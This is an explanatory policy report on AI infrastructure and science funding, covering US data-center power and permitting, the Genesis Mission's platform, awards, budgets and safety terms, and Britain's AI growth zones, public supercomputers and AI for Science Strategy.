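Generation costs are harder to assign to specific customers than transmission costs. In October, the Energy Department urged FERC to have PJM continuously track whether each large-load project opens, shrinks or is dropped, so that the customers responsible for new power plants pay for them (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). To offset its effect on the capacity auction, a data center would have to add about as much new supply as it uses, at roughly the same time.

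### On-site gas and the Texas permit pause

A developer can avoid much of the wait for a grid connection by generating power beside the data center. Gas is the usual choice because gas plants can run day and night and can start with a few turbines and add more. A site that never connects to the grid needs no transmission study and causes no network upgrades. But the developer needs spare turbines for breakdowns and maintenance, and neighbors are exposed to the exhaust. Large new gas demand could also raise fuel costs for other power plants.

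Many developers want both their own power plant and a grid connection. In December 2025 FERC told PJM to let data centers that share a power plant's connection buy transmission service up to a fixed limit. A 500 MW data center with 400 MW of its own generation could reserve 100 MW from the grid if it installs equipment that prevents it from drawing more. The grid company would need to plan for only a fifth of the data center's demand.

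An on-site power plant still needs permits, including an air pollution permit that the state usually issues. In September 2026 Governor Greg Abbott of Texas stopped all new environmental permits for data centers until state grid and water agencies finished their audits. *Texas politics may delay Chevron data centre decision* (Stan, 2026) reports that the order applied even to projects that generate their own power, which an August pause on grid connections had not affected. Data centers had become a major issue in the state's November elections, and candidates in both parties wanted tighter water rules.

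One of the affected projects was Kilby, near Pecos in West Texas. The oil company Chevron plans about 2.67 GW of gas turbines there to supply a Microsoft data center under a 20-year contract. Stan reported that the final investment decision could slip from the end of 2026 into 2027. Chevron said the project was still on track to produce power in 2028, and early earthworks continued while the developers waited for permits.

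The federal government had little power over the pause. Most of Texas has its own grid, which FERC's June orders do not cover, and Trump's permitting order can't replace a state's air permit. Texas was approving such plants again by November, when it cleared the gas engines for the Stargate campus in Shackelford County.

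## The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission supports scientific research that uses AI, whereas faster permits, federal land and electricity mainly help companies build data centers. President Trump launched it on November 24, 2025, with Executive Order 14363, which directed the Energy Department to combine federal research data, supercomputers and AI models into one system for researchers. The department also pays teams to do research with AI. The government could attach demanding conditions to these awards, because a university laboratory that depends on federal funding has more to lose by refusing them than a developer that can build on private land.

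### What the order set up

*Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025) compares the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The aim is to train scientific foundation models on government datasets and to create AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own) to test hypotheses and automate research. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, coordinates the participating agencies. Darío Gil, the Energy Department's under secretary for science and a former IBM research executive, directs the mission.

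The order names the system the American Science and Security Platform and gives it six parts:

- supercomputers at the national laboratories, and secure cloud computing;
- AI frameworks, including agents that explore possible designs and assess experimental results;
- computational tools for prediction, simulation and design;
- foundation models for particular scientific fields;
- secure access to federal, private, open and computer-generated datasets;
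- tools for experiments and manufacturing that AI can direct.

The priority fields are advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear fission and fusion, quantum information science, and semiconductors.

The mission's best-known goal comes from an Energy Department press release, not the order. The department promised to "double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade" (McKenzie, 2025, *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI*), which would take growth of about 7.2% a year. By July 2026 the White House described the goal as doubling the country's research output, which is harder to reach if research budgets shrink. If spending fell by 10%, each dollar would have to produce about 2.2 times as much research.

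Gil has listed many ways to judge the mission, including the creation of frontier models tailored to science, according to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026). But these models are research tools, so the department could build several without showing whether research had become more productive.

### The deadlines

Trump gave the department tasks due 60 to 270 days after he signed the order, and a report due within a year.

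| Deadline | Task | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| January 23, 2026 | Propose at least 20 research challenges to the White House | The administration published 26 in February |
| February 22 | Identify computers, storage and networks for the platform | A March presentation names laboratory facilities and cloud providers |
| March 24 | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add more | The same presentation includes data and model catalogs in the design |
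| July 22 | Review robotic laboratories that AI could direct | The July list of challenges includes autonomous laboratories |
| August 21 | Seek to demonstrate a first version of the platform on at least one challenge | The department promised award winners access in July and had unveiled the platform by November |
| November 24 | Send the president the first annual report | The order does not require publication |

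The evidence is clearest for the first task. Kratsios had 30 days to expand the department's list after receiving it, so the February list of 26 challenges fits the schedule. The list had grown to 33 by July, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026). The next three tasks were internal, and the department could have completed them without a public announcement.

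The August deadline mattered most because it was for a working system. In February Gil had promised a "minimum viable product" of the platform later in the year, FedScoop reported. *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) lists the platform's unveiling among the first year's achievements. A first version therefore exists, but its unveiling does not show that it helps with one of the challenges. The order required the department only to "seek to demonstrate" that it did, so missing the deadline would hardly have breached the order.

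It is unclear whether the annual report reached the president on time. The report has to cover the platform's status, the number and training of its users, research results including publications and prototypes, and the outcomes of partnerships with companies. Outsiders would need much the same information to judge the mission, but Trump did not order the department to release it.

### From data to model to experiment

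Department of Energy (2026) slides from March describe the platform as a set of layers. The bottom layer consists of computers, some in national laboratories and some belonging to cloud companies. The software above them stores data and includes secure enclaves, which are isolated areas for sensitive material. Further layers hold catalogs of data and models, services for training and simulation, and a framework for running agents. A separate security layer checks each user's identity, access rights and allotted computing time. Researchers use the platform through a common interface, the American Science Cloud. The design builds on an earlier department program to connect its computing facilities, so part of the platform would probably have existed without Genesis.

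One of the larger awards shows how a team might use it. In October 2026 the department chose Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private fusion company, to lead work on a digital twin of SPARC, a demonstration fusion device. SPARC is a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which magnets hold a plasma, or gas of charged particles, hot enough for atomic nuclei to fuse. A digital twin is a computer model of one machine that engineers keep correcting with measurements from that machine. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026), the twin is meant to simulate the device and optimize its operation. The steps below are typical of such a twin and may differ from the company's plan.

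The team would start with records from earlier fusion experiments. Instruments at different laboratories take readings at different rates and label them differently, so somebody has to clean and match the records before training a model on them. Gil told Wilkinson that making existing datasets ready for AI still required a huge amount of effort.

Physicists can also calculate how a plasma should behave, but a detailed simulation may take a supercomputer hours. The team would run many simulations in advance and train a neural network to reproduce their results. Suppose a full simulation takes ten hours and the network takes one second. Checking 10,000 combinations of magnet current and heating one at a time would take more than 11 years with the simulation and less than three hours with the network.

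An agent could then search for the combinations most likely to keep the plasma stable. The team would check the best few with full simulations before operators tried them on SPARC, and the measurements would go back into the twin. The checks are necessary because a neural network is reliable only near the conditions it was trained on, and a new device is likely to operate outside them. If the twin works, operators will still need experiments but will waste fewer of them on settings that fail.

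Some fields are short of data, not computing power. Another October award went to the University of California San Diego, where a team plans to enlarge the database of known RNA structures fivefold and train models on it. RNA carries out many tasks in cells, and its shape affects what it does, but too few of these shapes have been measured for a faster computer to help the team much.

### Scarce supercomputers

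The national laboratories already have some of the world's most powerful computers, but many are designed for simulation. Simulations usually need very precise numbers because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. AI training can use much less precise numbers, and chips that specialize in low-precision arithmetic do far more calculations per second. Gil therefore wants a new generation of AI supercomputers to complement the older ones, Nextgov reported. The department's March slides mention one of them, Equinox at Argonne National Laboratory, and "novel public-private partnerships" as a way to add capacity.

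Researchers will have to compete for time on these machines. In *Accelerating Biological and Environmental Research (BER) with AI* (2026), a presentation to biologists considering applying, Department of Energy officials warned that they expected demand for computing and storage to exceed supply. They planned to allocate computing time separately after choosing the projects, so a team could win money to train a model before knowing how much computing it would get. Three days after the presentation, the department amended its call for proposals to make computing availability a factor in choosing projects, which may help prevent the worst mismatches between funding and computing.

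### What the companies contribute

Companies are supposed to supply some of the missing capacity. Twenty-four organizations signed agreements with the Department of Energy in December 2025, according to its announcement, *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*. EnergyNow (2025) reported that OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding to deploy its frontier models in the laboratories' research environments. Anthropic offered its Claude models and a dedicated team of engineers to build agents and connect Claude to the laboratories' tools. The start-ups Cerebras and Groq were to supply AI chips.

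Since February 2026 the main channel for such help has been the Genesis Mission Consortium. According to the Department of Energy (2026), by July its members included 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropies, all 17 of the department's national laboratories, and five nuclear weapons plants and sites. These members had promised more than $800 million. Gil put the number of participating organizations at around 70 in November, and Wilkinson reported that industry's commitments had reached $2.5 billion.

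Most of the companies' $2.5 billion in contributions is in kind, including computing time, access to models, and "tokens", the units of text by which AI companies charge for their services. The companies probably valued these at their usual prices, so the contributions may cost them much less than $2.5 billion. The laboratories may still gain the full value if they would otherwise have bought the same services, but less if they accept them because they are free. The companies also benefit, because scientists who build their methods around one company's model may become paying customers.

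A research team can win an award without belonging to the consortium, and winning one does not make it a member. The consortium runs a matching service for applicants who need partners.

### The 297 projects

On March 17, 2026, the department offered $293.76 million for proposals on 21 topics, including fusion, critical minerals and cybersecurity for AI-driven research (Inside Government Contracts' *DOE Announces a New Funding Opportunity Under the Genesis Mission* (2026)). Gil told Axios that the response was about two and a half times the department's previous record (Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026)).

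The Genesis Mission offers awards of two sizes. A Phase I team gets $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months to build a research workflow that uses AI and measure whether AI gives it an advantage. After six months, the Department of Energy decides whether the team may go on to Phase II, which is for larger teams and usually pays $2 million to $5 million a year for three years. The department's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026) warns that only "a small fraction" of Phase I teams will advance; the other projects will end.

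This is a sensible way to fund an unproven method. The department can try hundreds of ideas cheaply and then concentrate on the few that work, provided it is strict at the six-month review. But the timetable is tight. The department named the first winners on July 22, and their provisional deadline for Phase II applications is December 17, less than five months later. Some teams may have to apply before they have much to report.

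In July, the Department of Energy selected 278 projects for negotiation, keeping the right to drop any of them before paying. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Although companies lead few projects, they make up 157 of the 342 participating institutions. The largest project would receive $60 million over three years to use AI to build nuclear plants faster and run them more cheaply.

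In October the department added six Phase I projects and 12 Phase II projects. The Phase II awards total $159 million, or about $13 million each. Besides the SPARC twin and the RNA database, they cover particle physics, geothermal energy, rare-earth extraction, enzyme design, particle accelerators, quantum computing and microchips that can survive in space. The department puts its total for the first year at 297 projects, one more than the two announcements add up to.

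None of those 12 teams came from a Genesis Phase I project. The department let teams apply directly for Phase II if they believed they had already met the goals of Phase I, and Gil said in October that the winners had already demonstrated what was possible. Their early results therefore can't count as effects of the mission. The larger awards may let the teams do much more than they otherwise could, but it will take years to find out.

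For-profit companies must pay at least 20% of the cost of their research and at least half the cost of any commercial demonstration. The department also expects companies to receive no more than about 20% of a project's federal funding. If it holds the SPARC project to that guideline, most of the federal money will go to the laboratories and universities that work with Commonwealth Fusion Systems, even though the company leads the project.

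### New money and old

McKenzie noted that Trump's order committed no funding to the mission. The large sums announced since then come from different sources and do not form a single budget.

| Amount | What it consists of | Is it new federal money? |
|---|---|---|
| $320 million, December 2025 | First awards, mostly to national laboratories | Partly, from the 2025 tax law |
| $293.76 million, March 2026 | The call for proposals | No, from funds the department already had |
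| Over $5 billion, July 2026 | Commitments from more than 15 agencies | Mostly unclear |
| $2.5 billion, November 2026 | Companies' computing, model access and other support | No, and mostly in kind |
| $1.2 billion, fiscal 2027 request | Budget for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office | It would have been, at least in part, but both chambers rejected it |
| Up to $467.8 million, fiscal 2027 | Senate draft for Genesis work in three Energy Department offices | Not yet law |

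The $320 million came from Trump's 2025 tax law and "other DOE appropriations", according to *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (insideHPC, 2025). *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that Argonne received $30 million of it for work on scientific AI models. The department described the money for its March call as "current and prior fiscal year funds", which Congress had already appropriated.

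The $5 billion figure is the hardest to interpret. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) calls the money "Federal commitments" and describes the agencies' contributions as research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and facilities. The government had mostly paid for the datasets and facilities already, though they may still be valuable. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that Kratsios told a House committee on the day of the announcement that the money would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies.

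FedScoop's figures account for about $2 billion of the headline figure. The Defense Department expected to commit over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and more than $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027. NSF announced over $400 million for 20 test beds, where researchers can try out new methods, and $100 million to prepare datasets for AI. The $1.3 billion, about a quarter of the headline figure, was for a fiscal year that had not yet begun.

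Kratsios also told the committee that total federal research funding would fall in 2027. An agency with a shrinking budget can spend more on AI only by spending less on something else. So even if the full $5 billion appears, much of it will probably be moved from other federal science rather than added to the total. That could still be worthwhile if AI makes research much more productive, but the announcement doesn't mention that other work would get less money.

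For fiscal 2027 the White House requested $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. Its request for all the programs under Gil was $8.38 billion, only $116 million more than the year before, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*. If that total included the new office, as Gil's role suggests, the department would have had to fund most of the office by moving existing programs into it or cutting them.

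Both chambers rejected the request but not the mission itself. According to the House Appropriations Committee, the House bill would raise the budget of the Office of Science, the department's main funder of basic research, by $125 million to $8.525 billion, with more support for supercomputers, quantum computing and AI, including Genesis. The committee also asked for more detail on the mission's cost and infrastructure needs, the American Geophysical Union reported (AGU, 2026). The Senate's draft would provide about 39% of what the White House requested for the office, but the two amounts cover different sets of programs.

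The Senate's $467.8 million would easily pay for the large projects already under way. Spread evenly over three years, the October Phase II awards and the nuclear project cost about $73 million a year. The rest would have to cover the platform, new computers, staff and the next round of awards, and AI supercomputers could quickly use it up. Gil told Wilkinson that the mission was "limited by funding at the scale of the impact we ought to be having". He has also asked Congress to establish the mission in law, which now rests on an order that a later president could revoke.

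Congress had not passed a fiscal 2027 budget for the mission by late November. A stopgap law keeps the department and its laboratories at fiscal 2026 funding levels until midnight on December 11, 2026. Another stopgap would probably let current work continue but make expansion hard. The later years of the Phase II awards depend on future appropriations whatever happens in December.

### The charge that Genesis took money from other research

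In March 2026 nuclear physicists at the national laboratories learned that the Department of Energy would cut their research budgets for the year by about a third, according to Almeida (2026), who writes for a company that sells grant-writing software. Congress had rejected a proposed 7% cut to the department's Office of Science and kept the office's funding fairly steady. Almeida concluded that the department had taken money from traditional research grants to pay for Genesis.

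In an interview around the mission's first anniversary, Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

Almeida is not a strong source, but the charge is plausible. The department paid for its March call with existing funds that could have supported other work. A steady total for the Office of Science doesn't disprove the charge, because grants can still shrink within it. The best evidence would be a program-by-program comparison of what physicists received before and after Genesis began.

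That comparison would also have to include money that went back to the same fields. One of the October awards is for particle physics calculations led by MIT, and several topics in the March call concern nuclear physics or accelerators. A physicist whose grant shrank could have applied for a Genesis award, but only for a project that uses AI, which makes it a poor substitute for funding to build a new detector or support graduate students.

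Members of Congress have complained about federal science agencies more broadly. Representative Zoe Lofgren, who is likely to lead the House science committee when Democrats take control in January 2027, accused agencies of withholding money so that they could move it to "their own pet projects" (Alder (2026), in *House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'*). At the July hearing, lawmakers had asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants, and he said he wasn't aware of the details. Lofgren wants Congress to write more specific instructions into spending laws. These could protect older programs from Genesis, and would also leave Gil less freedom to build it from several budgets.

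### Safety terms in the order, awards and agreements

The order's conditions concern security. The platform must comply with federal rules on classified information, supply chains and cybersecurity. Outside partners who use its data, models or computers must meet "uniform and stringent" standards and obey privacy and export-control laws. The energy secretary must establish procedures to vet everyone who wants access.

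These rules could prevent harm. The platform may eventually hold health records, company secrets and data from nuclear weapons laboratories, and a thief could do more with them if they were stored together than if they were scattered across 17 laboratories. Vetting users could also reduce misuse, because people without access can't ask the platform's models for help with a weapon. But the order contains no model-safety condition, so nobody has to test whether a model has dangerous capabilities or whether an agent in charge of laboratory equipment behaves as its operators intend.

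The department could have added such terms in its call for proposals. It made the awards as "other transactions". These agreements are exempt from most of the rules for federal contracts and grants, according to the Department of Energy's *Guide to Other Transactions* (2023). The department therefore has a lot of freedom over the terms, but it also has to write in many protections that would apply automatically to an ordinary grant.

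A model-safety term would be most useful in biology. The March call invited proposals on designing biological systems, engineering communities of microbes, and predicting an organism's traits from its genes. Most of this work has nothing to do with weapons, but a model that can predict which genetic changes make a microbe hardier could help someone who wants to cause harm as well as a biofuel company.

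The department's presentation to biologists summarized who could apply, how reviewers would judge proposals and what winners would have to sign. The summary included no terms on biosafety, misuse or model evaluation, although the full call takes precedence over it. Reviewers were to consider scientific merit, methods, the team and the budget, along with commercial potential for applied projects. Every Phase I team must evaluate whether AI improves the research, but a dangerous model could pass that evaluation.

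The Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* include separate documents for data use, data rights and patents, but none for model evaluation. A safety term could still appear in the main agreement. The department can impose a condition on everyone in a project. A July 2026 clause in Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract* (2026) sets data-rights terms for national laboratories that win Genesis awards and requires them to pass its terms on to every partner they pay.

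The government has less leverage to set conditions in its agreements with AI companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic are giving it access to their models and could leave if they disliked the terms. Public accounts of the agreements mostly describe what each company will supply. Laboratory scientists may well discover flaws or dangerous abilities as they use the models, and the companies would have good reason to listen, but any response would be voluntary.

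Some Genesis projects address safety in a broader sense. One challenge from July is to detect outbreaks and biological attacks early and trace their origins. It is one of six in NIH's *Bio Genesis Mission*, the biomedical part of the program. Another topic in the March call is cybersecurity for research that AI helps to run. These projects use AI to reduce danger, or protect the systems it runs on, but they place no limits on the models that other teams build.

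The White House's July list also includes a challenge to speed up the design, testing and certification of conventional and nuclear weapons components with AI agents. The National Nuclear Security Administration handles the security challenges separately from the March call, so the terms of that call don't show what rules apply to them. Mistakes in this work could have serious consequences, and weapons engineers have their own long-standing procedures for testing components.

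Gil favors openness for the rest of science. In an article in *Science* the day after the launch, he and the Stanford physicist Kathryn Moler argued that scientists must use AI to produce verifiable results, with data, code and methods open to public scrutiny, which would help other researchers catch a model's errors. In August 2026 the Department of Energy launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative, which its page *The Genesis Mission* (2025) lists among the mission's activities. The department says the initiative is meant to rally scientists around shared models with open weights.

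Anyone can download a model with open weights and run it on their own computer, outside the platform's vetting and access controls. This matters little for a model of rare-earth chemistry, but the department would need to test a powerful biology model for dangerous capabilities before releasing its weights, because it could not take them back afterward.

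## Britain: growth zones, public computers and AI for science

Britain backs data centers, public computers and AI for science under the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a set of 50 recommendations by the technology investor Matt Clifford that the government published on January 13, 2025. Prime Minister Keir Starmer agreed to take all of them forward, which the UK government (2025) called "a marked move from the previous government's approach".

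The plan led to AI growth zones, which offer data-center developers "enhanced access to power and streamlined planning approvals", according to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament. The government also promised to make its public AI computing capacity at least 20 times larger by 2030 and set up a sovereign AI unit to support British AI companies.

Britain's target of a twentyfold increase over five years requires growth of about 82% a year. The leading AI supercomputers have been doubling every nine months, which would make them about 100 times larger in five years. Britain could therefore meet its target and still see its public computers fall to about a fifth of their starting size relative to the leading private ones. The new capacity could still be very useful to scientists, since most research needs far less compute than a frontier model.

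In January 2026 DSIT, the technology ministry, reported that the government had met 38 of the 50 commitments. That count doesn't show whether the data centers have been built, and the same report listed moving the growth zones "from designation to delivery" as work still to do.

### How a growth zone works

The law firm CMS's *UK AI Opportunities Action Plan 2026 progress report* lists five zones that the government had designated by January 2026: Culham in Oxfordshire, the North East of England, North Wales, South Wales, and Lanarkshire in Scotland. Ministers announced the North East zone in September 2025. It is centered on North Tyneside, where the Cobalt Park business park already has data centers, and on Blyth, a port in Northumberland.

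According to DSIT's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025), a team in the ministry looks for suitable sites and investors and takes them through an assessment. Each chosen zone gets an account manager and a taskforce in which developers, utilities and officials try to clear obstacles. DSIT modeled these taskforces on the one in the North East.

A data center in England usually needs planning permission from the local council. DSIT is paying £4.5 million for a national team of planning experts to advise councils, and wants national policy to give "significant weight" to growth zones. Ministers can also protect land from conflicting development, or "call in" an application and take the decision away from the council. A few very large projects go through a separate national process that is supposed to take 18 months. The government is considering whether it can cut that to 12.

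DSIT says the wait for electricity is the biggest obstacle. As in the United States, the queue for grid connections contains many speculative projects. When one of them drops out, officials want to be able to give its capacity to a growth zone or another project they consider strategically important. They also want to reserve capacity at a particular substation before a developer is ready to use it. DSIT is also exploring ways for developers to build their own high-voltage lines and substations. It estimates that these measures together could bring power to a site up to five years sooner.

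These measures mostly change who gets power first. If a data center moves up the queue, a factory or housing development may wait longer, unless the data center takes capacity reserved for a project that would never have been built. Chapman (2026) noted in *UK Budget 2026* that the government would have to balance priority for data centers against the needs of other electricity users.

Some zones will also get cheaper electricity from April 2027 if Parliament passes the necessary legislation in time. Scotland often has more wind power than the lines to the south can carry. The grid operator then pays wind farms to switch off and pays power stations elsewhere to replace them. Data centers in Scotland or northern England can reduce these payments by using some of the surplus, and the government plans to pass the savings on to them.

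The discount would be up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in the North East. DSIT says a 500 MW data center could save up to £80 million a year. That matches the Scottish rate if the data center uses 76% of its maximum power on average. At that level of use, the same data center in the North East would save about £47 million. DSIT lists no discount for Culham or the two Welsh zones, where extra demand would do less to relieve the bottleneck.

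The government says other customers will pay nothing extra, but if it overestimates what a data center saves the system and sets the discount too high, they will have to cover the difference. The savings vary because a data center runs day and night. It uses surplus wind power when it is windy but adds to demand on calm evenings, when the grid may need expensive gas plants. DSIT plans to review the scheme in 2030.

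English councils will keep all the growth in business rates, a tax on commercial property, from their zones for 25 years. DSIT expects this to bring in £5 million to £10 million a year for each finished site, or £125 million to £250 million over 25 years. The developer pays the normal tax, and the national government gives up its share. In Pike County, Ohio, by contrast, the developer of the Portsmouth campus would get a property tax exemption and make negotiated payments instead. Each zone also gets up to £5 million to help local people and businesses adopt AI.

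### What the North East zone added

The government said the North East zone would attract up to £20 billion of investment. In response to a freedom of information request from Spotlight on Corruption, a campaign group, DSIT said the figure was an estimate of the additional investment needed to use the site's electricity supply, so no company had committed the money. The group also found that ten large data centers in the region had received planning permission in March 2025, six months before the zone existed, and that nobody planned to build others. EuropeanPowell (2026), who advised on the group's report, concluded in the blog post *Zoned by the Applicants* that the government had simply renamed an existing project.

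The renaming charge comes from a critic of the program, but the strongest evidence for it is DSIT's own reply and the date of the permissions. They were granted before the zone existed, so faster planning under the zone can't have caused them. The charge is slightly overstated, because the zone might still help the developers get power or find customers, and the discount could make the site more attractive from 2027. But as of late 2026 there was little sign that the zone had caused any construction.

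The same problem affects the national total. In January 2026 DSIT wrote that the five zones were "generating £28.2 billion in investment" and creating more than 15,000 jobs. Three months later a minister made a much weaker claim, telling Parliament that the zones had "the potential to deliver £28 billion". If the total includes the full £20 billion for the North East, about 70% of it is an estimate of what somebody would have to spend. Job projections are also disputed. A report by the group Verdant found that British data centers would create only a quarter of the jobs that the industry body techUK projects (Stan, 2026, *Burnham won't pause UK data centres as jobs claims disputed*).

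Other zones are at an early stage. At Culham, the home of Britain's national fusion laboratory, CMS reported that a pilot was exploring whether small nuclear reactors and renewable energy could power data centers of up to 500 MW. DSIT also wants to place a zone near planned small reactors in North Wales. The Cabinet Office's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment* (August 2026) reports that the zone has secured that sum and that the computer maker Dell will set up a Scottish base. This figure is more concrete than an estimate based on a power supply, but at Epoch AI's typical cost per gigawatt it would pay for only a small AI data center.

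### Stargate UK

The North East zone's best-known project has stalled. In September 2025 OpenAI, Nvidia and the British cloud company Nscale announced Stargate UK, which would run OpenAI's models on computers in Britain. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* listed Cobalt Park as one of several sites. OpenAI said it would "explore" using up to 8,000 Nvidia processors in early 2026 and perhaps 31,000 later.

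This was a small project by American standards. In standard Nvidia cabinets, the computing equipment would need about 11 MW for 8,000 processors and about 43 MW for 31,000, or about 5% of the power used by the computing equipment at Abilene. The project would still have been a big change for Cobalt Park, which had about 35 MW of total data-center capacity, according to Computer Weekly.

On April 9, 2026, OpenAI paused the project. It said it would go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" made long-term investment possible. Computer Weekly reported that OpenAI's regulatory concerns included copyright, which affects what material developers can use to train models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) gave another explanation, that OpenAI was cutting back ambitious spending plans before going public. OpenAI had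 also dropped the expansion of Abilene a month earlier.

In *AI Growth Zones*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) said that neither energy pricing nor the regulatory environment had changed since the zone was announced. If so, OpenAI already knew about both problems when it announced Stargate UK, which makes Bloomberg's explanation more convincing. But the answer is also awkward for the government, which had promised cheaper electricity in the zone. Five months later the price was the same, and the discount was still a year away.

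Narayan added that Cobalt Park was talking to other possible customers and that the program did not depend on any one investor. OpenAI had committed only to exploring the use of the chips, so it could leave without breaking a promise. Its July 2025 memorandum of understanding with the government covered both infrastructure and the use of AI in public services. According to ITPro's *OpenAI hits the brakes on Stargate UK infrastructure project*, OpenAI said after the pause that it was still delivering on its commitments to bring frontier AI into public services. That part of the agreement could bring OpenAI customers, while the data center would mostly have been an expense.

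### The AI Research Resource and Isambard-AI

The government has delivered more where it buys the computers itself. The AI Research Resource, a group of public computers, gives free computing time to researchers, small and medium-sized companies, and the public sector, according to Narayan (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence*. Its largest new machine, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, opened in July 2025, six months after the action plan.

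Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia processors, each roughly equal to one H100. This is a huge improvement for a British university team that had been sharing a few dozen chips, but SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 is about 270 times larger. Twenty machines the size of Isambard-AI would have about 109,000 H100-equivalents, close to the size of the world's leading AI site in mid-2024.

The government is also spending £36 million to upgrade the resource's DAWN supercomputer at Cambridge, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. DSIT expected the upgrade to raise Cambridge's capacity sixfold by spring 2026. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, reported that up to £250 million more will go to cloud computing. Renting computing capacity lets the government expand without waiting for a new building, but it owns none of the equipment when the contract ends.

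Because users pay nothing, officials have to decide who gets time. They do this partly through calls for particular kinds of research, including one for AI-for-science projects that opened on November 21, 2025, according to the Henry Royce Institute's *Government launches AI for Science Strategy* (2025). Companies may also get time through the sovereign AI unit, which can offer national computing time as part of its support.

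These choices matter because a team that trained a model on 1,000 of Isambard-AI's processors would occupy 18% of the machine for a month, capacity that could instead serve 100 teams using ten processors each. Officials could favor large projects, which might produce a competitive British model, or small ones, which would help far more researchers. The cloud contracts may ease this trade-off.

### The supercomputer that Edinburgh lost and regained

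The government's record at Edinburgh is worse. In August 2024, a month after taking office, Labour shelved £800 million that the previous government had promised for an exascale supercomputer there, a machine that can do a billion billion calculations a second. It also shelved £500 million for the AI Research Resource. Ministers said their predecessors had never budgeted for either. Five months later they promised to expand the AI Research Resource twentyfold, and in June 2025 the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, revived the Edinburgh project with £750 million.

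The new machine will replace Archer2, Edinburgh's existing national supercomputer, and will serve many sciences besides AI, including those that depend on detailed simulations. In January 2025 the government extended Archer2's life to November 2026, according to DSIT. The government also promised a new facility to double the capacity of the AI Research Resource, according to SCL's *UK Government issues response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025).

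The National Audit Office (NAO), which examines public spending for Parliament, reviewed Britain's research infrastructure in March 2026. It singled out the delay in buying a new supercomputer and found that Britain had fallen behind its international competitors (NAO, *UK research infrastructure better reflects national priorities but university maintenance lags*). The £750 million estimate covers building and operating the machine, with an allowance for unexpected costs (NAO, *DSIT's investment in research infrastructure*, 2026), so not all of it will be spent on hardware.

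The NAO blamed delays to key projects on fragmented funding and "too optimistic" business cases, according to Computer Weekly's *UK falls behind on supercomputing amid slow investment, NAO warns*. Across UKRI's main infrastructure fund, only 58% of projects reported no major threat to their agreed outcomes. But the NAO also found that DSIT had become more active in steering money toward national priorities.

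Cancelling and reviving the project took ten months, and procurement delays added to that. Ministers had reason to question an unfunded promise, but they ended up paying for a similar project that started later. Archer2 was extended on the assumption that a replacement would arrive fairly soon. If the replacement were late and Archer2 were not extended again, some scientists would have no national machine for their simulations.

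Officials use the figure of £2 billion in two ways, which makes the budget hard to follow. Narayan told Parliament that up to £2 billion would go to public compute by 2030, including the Edinburgh machine. The AI for Science Strategy gives £2 billion as the investment in the whole action plan between 2026 and 2030. If both figures refer to the same money, more than a third of it goes to the Edinburgh machine.

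### The AI for Science Strategy

In November 2025, days before Trump launched the Genesis Mission, DSIT published its strategy for using AI in research. The *AI for Science Strategy* directs up to £137 million of the £2 billion to this work. That is about 7%, and well below the $293.76 million the US Energy Department offered in its first large call for Genesis proposals. The strategy's first "mission" is to speed up research on new drugs and treatments.

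The strategy argues that scientific AI has moved from prediction to action. In biology, for example, models that predict the shapes of known proteins led to models that design new ones. But testing the designs is slow, as the American AI Action Plan also noted.

Automated laboratories are meant to speed up the testing. In a search for a better battery material, for instance, an AI model would propose a recipe, robots would mix, heat and test it, and the model would use the measurements to choose the next recipe. The robots can work overnight and record failures as thoroughly as successes, which gives the model better data than published papers, where failures rarely appear. Such a laboratory works best when an experiment is short and easy to measure, and would help much less with a drug trial that has to follow patients for years.

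On November 24, 2025, the Sovereign AI Unit invited teams that build these laboratories to come forward. It asked for systems that combine AI-driven experiments with continuous analysis of the results, according to a notice for businesses, *Sovereign AI Open Call* (2025). The call offered no grants, but the unit would work with the chosen teams to decide what help they needed, such as funding, computing time or partnerships. This could stop the government from buying equipment that nobody needs, but it also meant teams had to apply without knowing what they might get.

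The unit has up to £500 million to support British AI companies. It has also paid for shared data, including the OpenBind consortium's collection of molecular structures for drug discovery. Unlike an investment in one company, a shared dataset can help a whole field without officials having to predict which companies will succeed. In October 2026 the government announced another £60 million for direct investments. In June, Starmer had announced a compute strategy for British start-ups alongside £1.1 billion for the chip industry, according to Computer Weekly's *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment* (2026).

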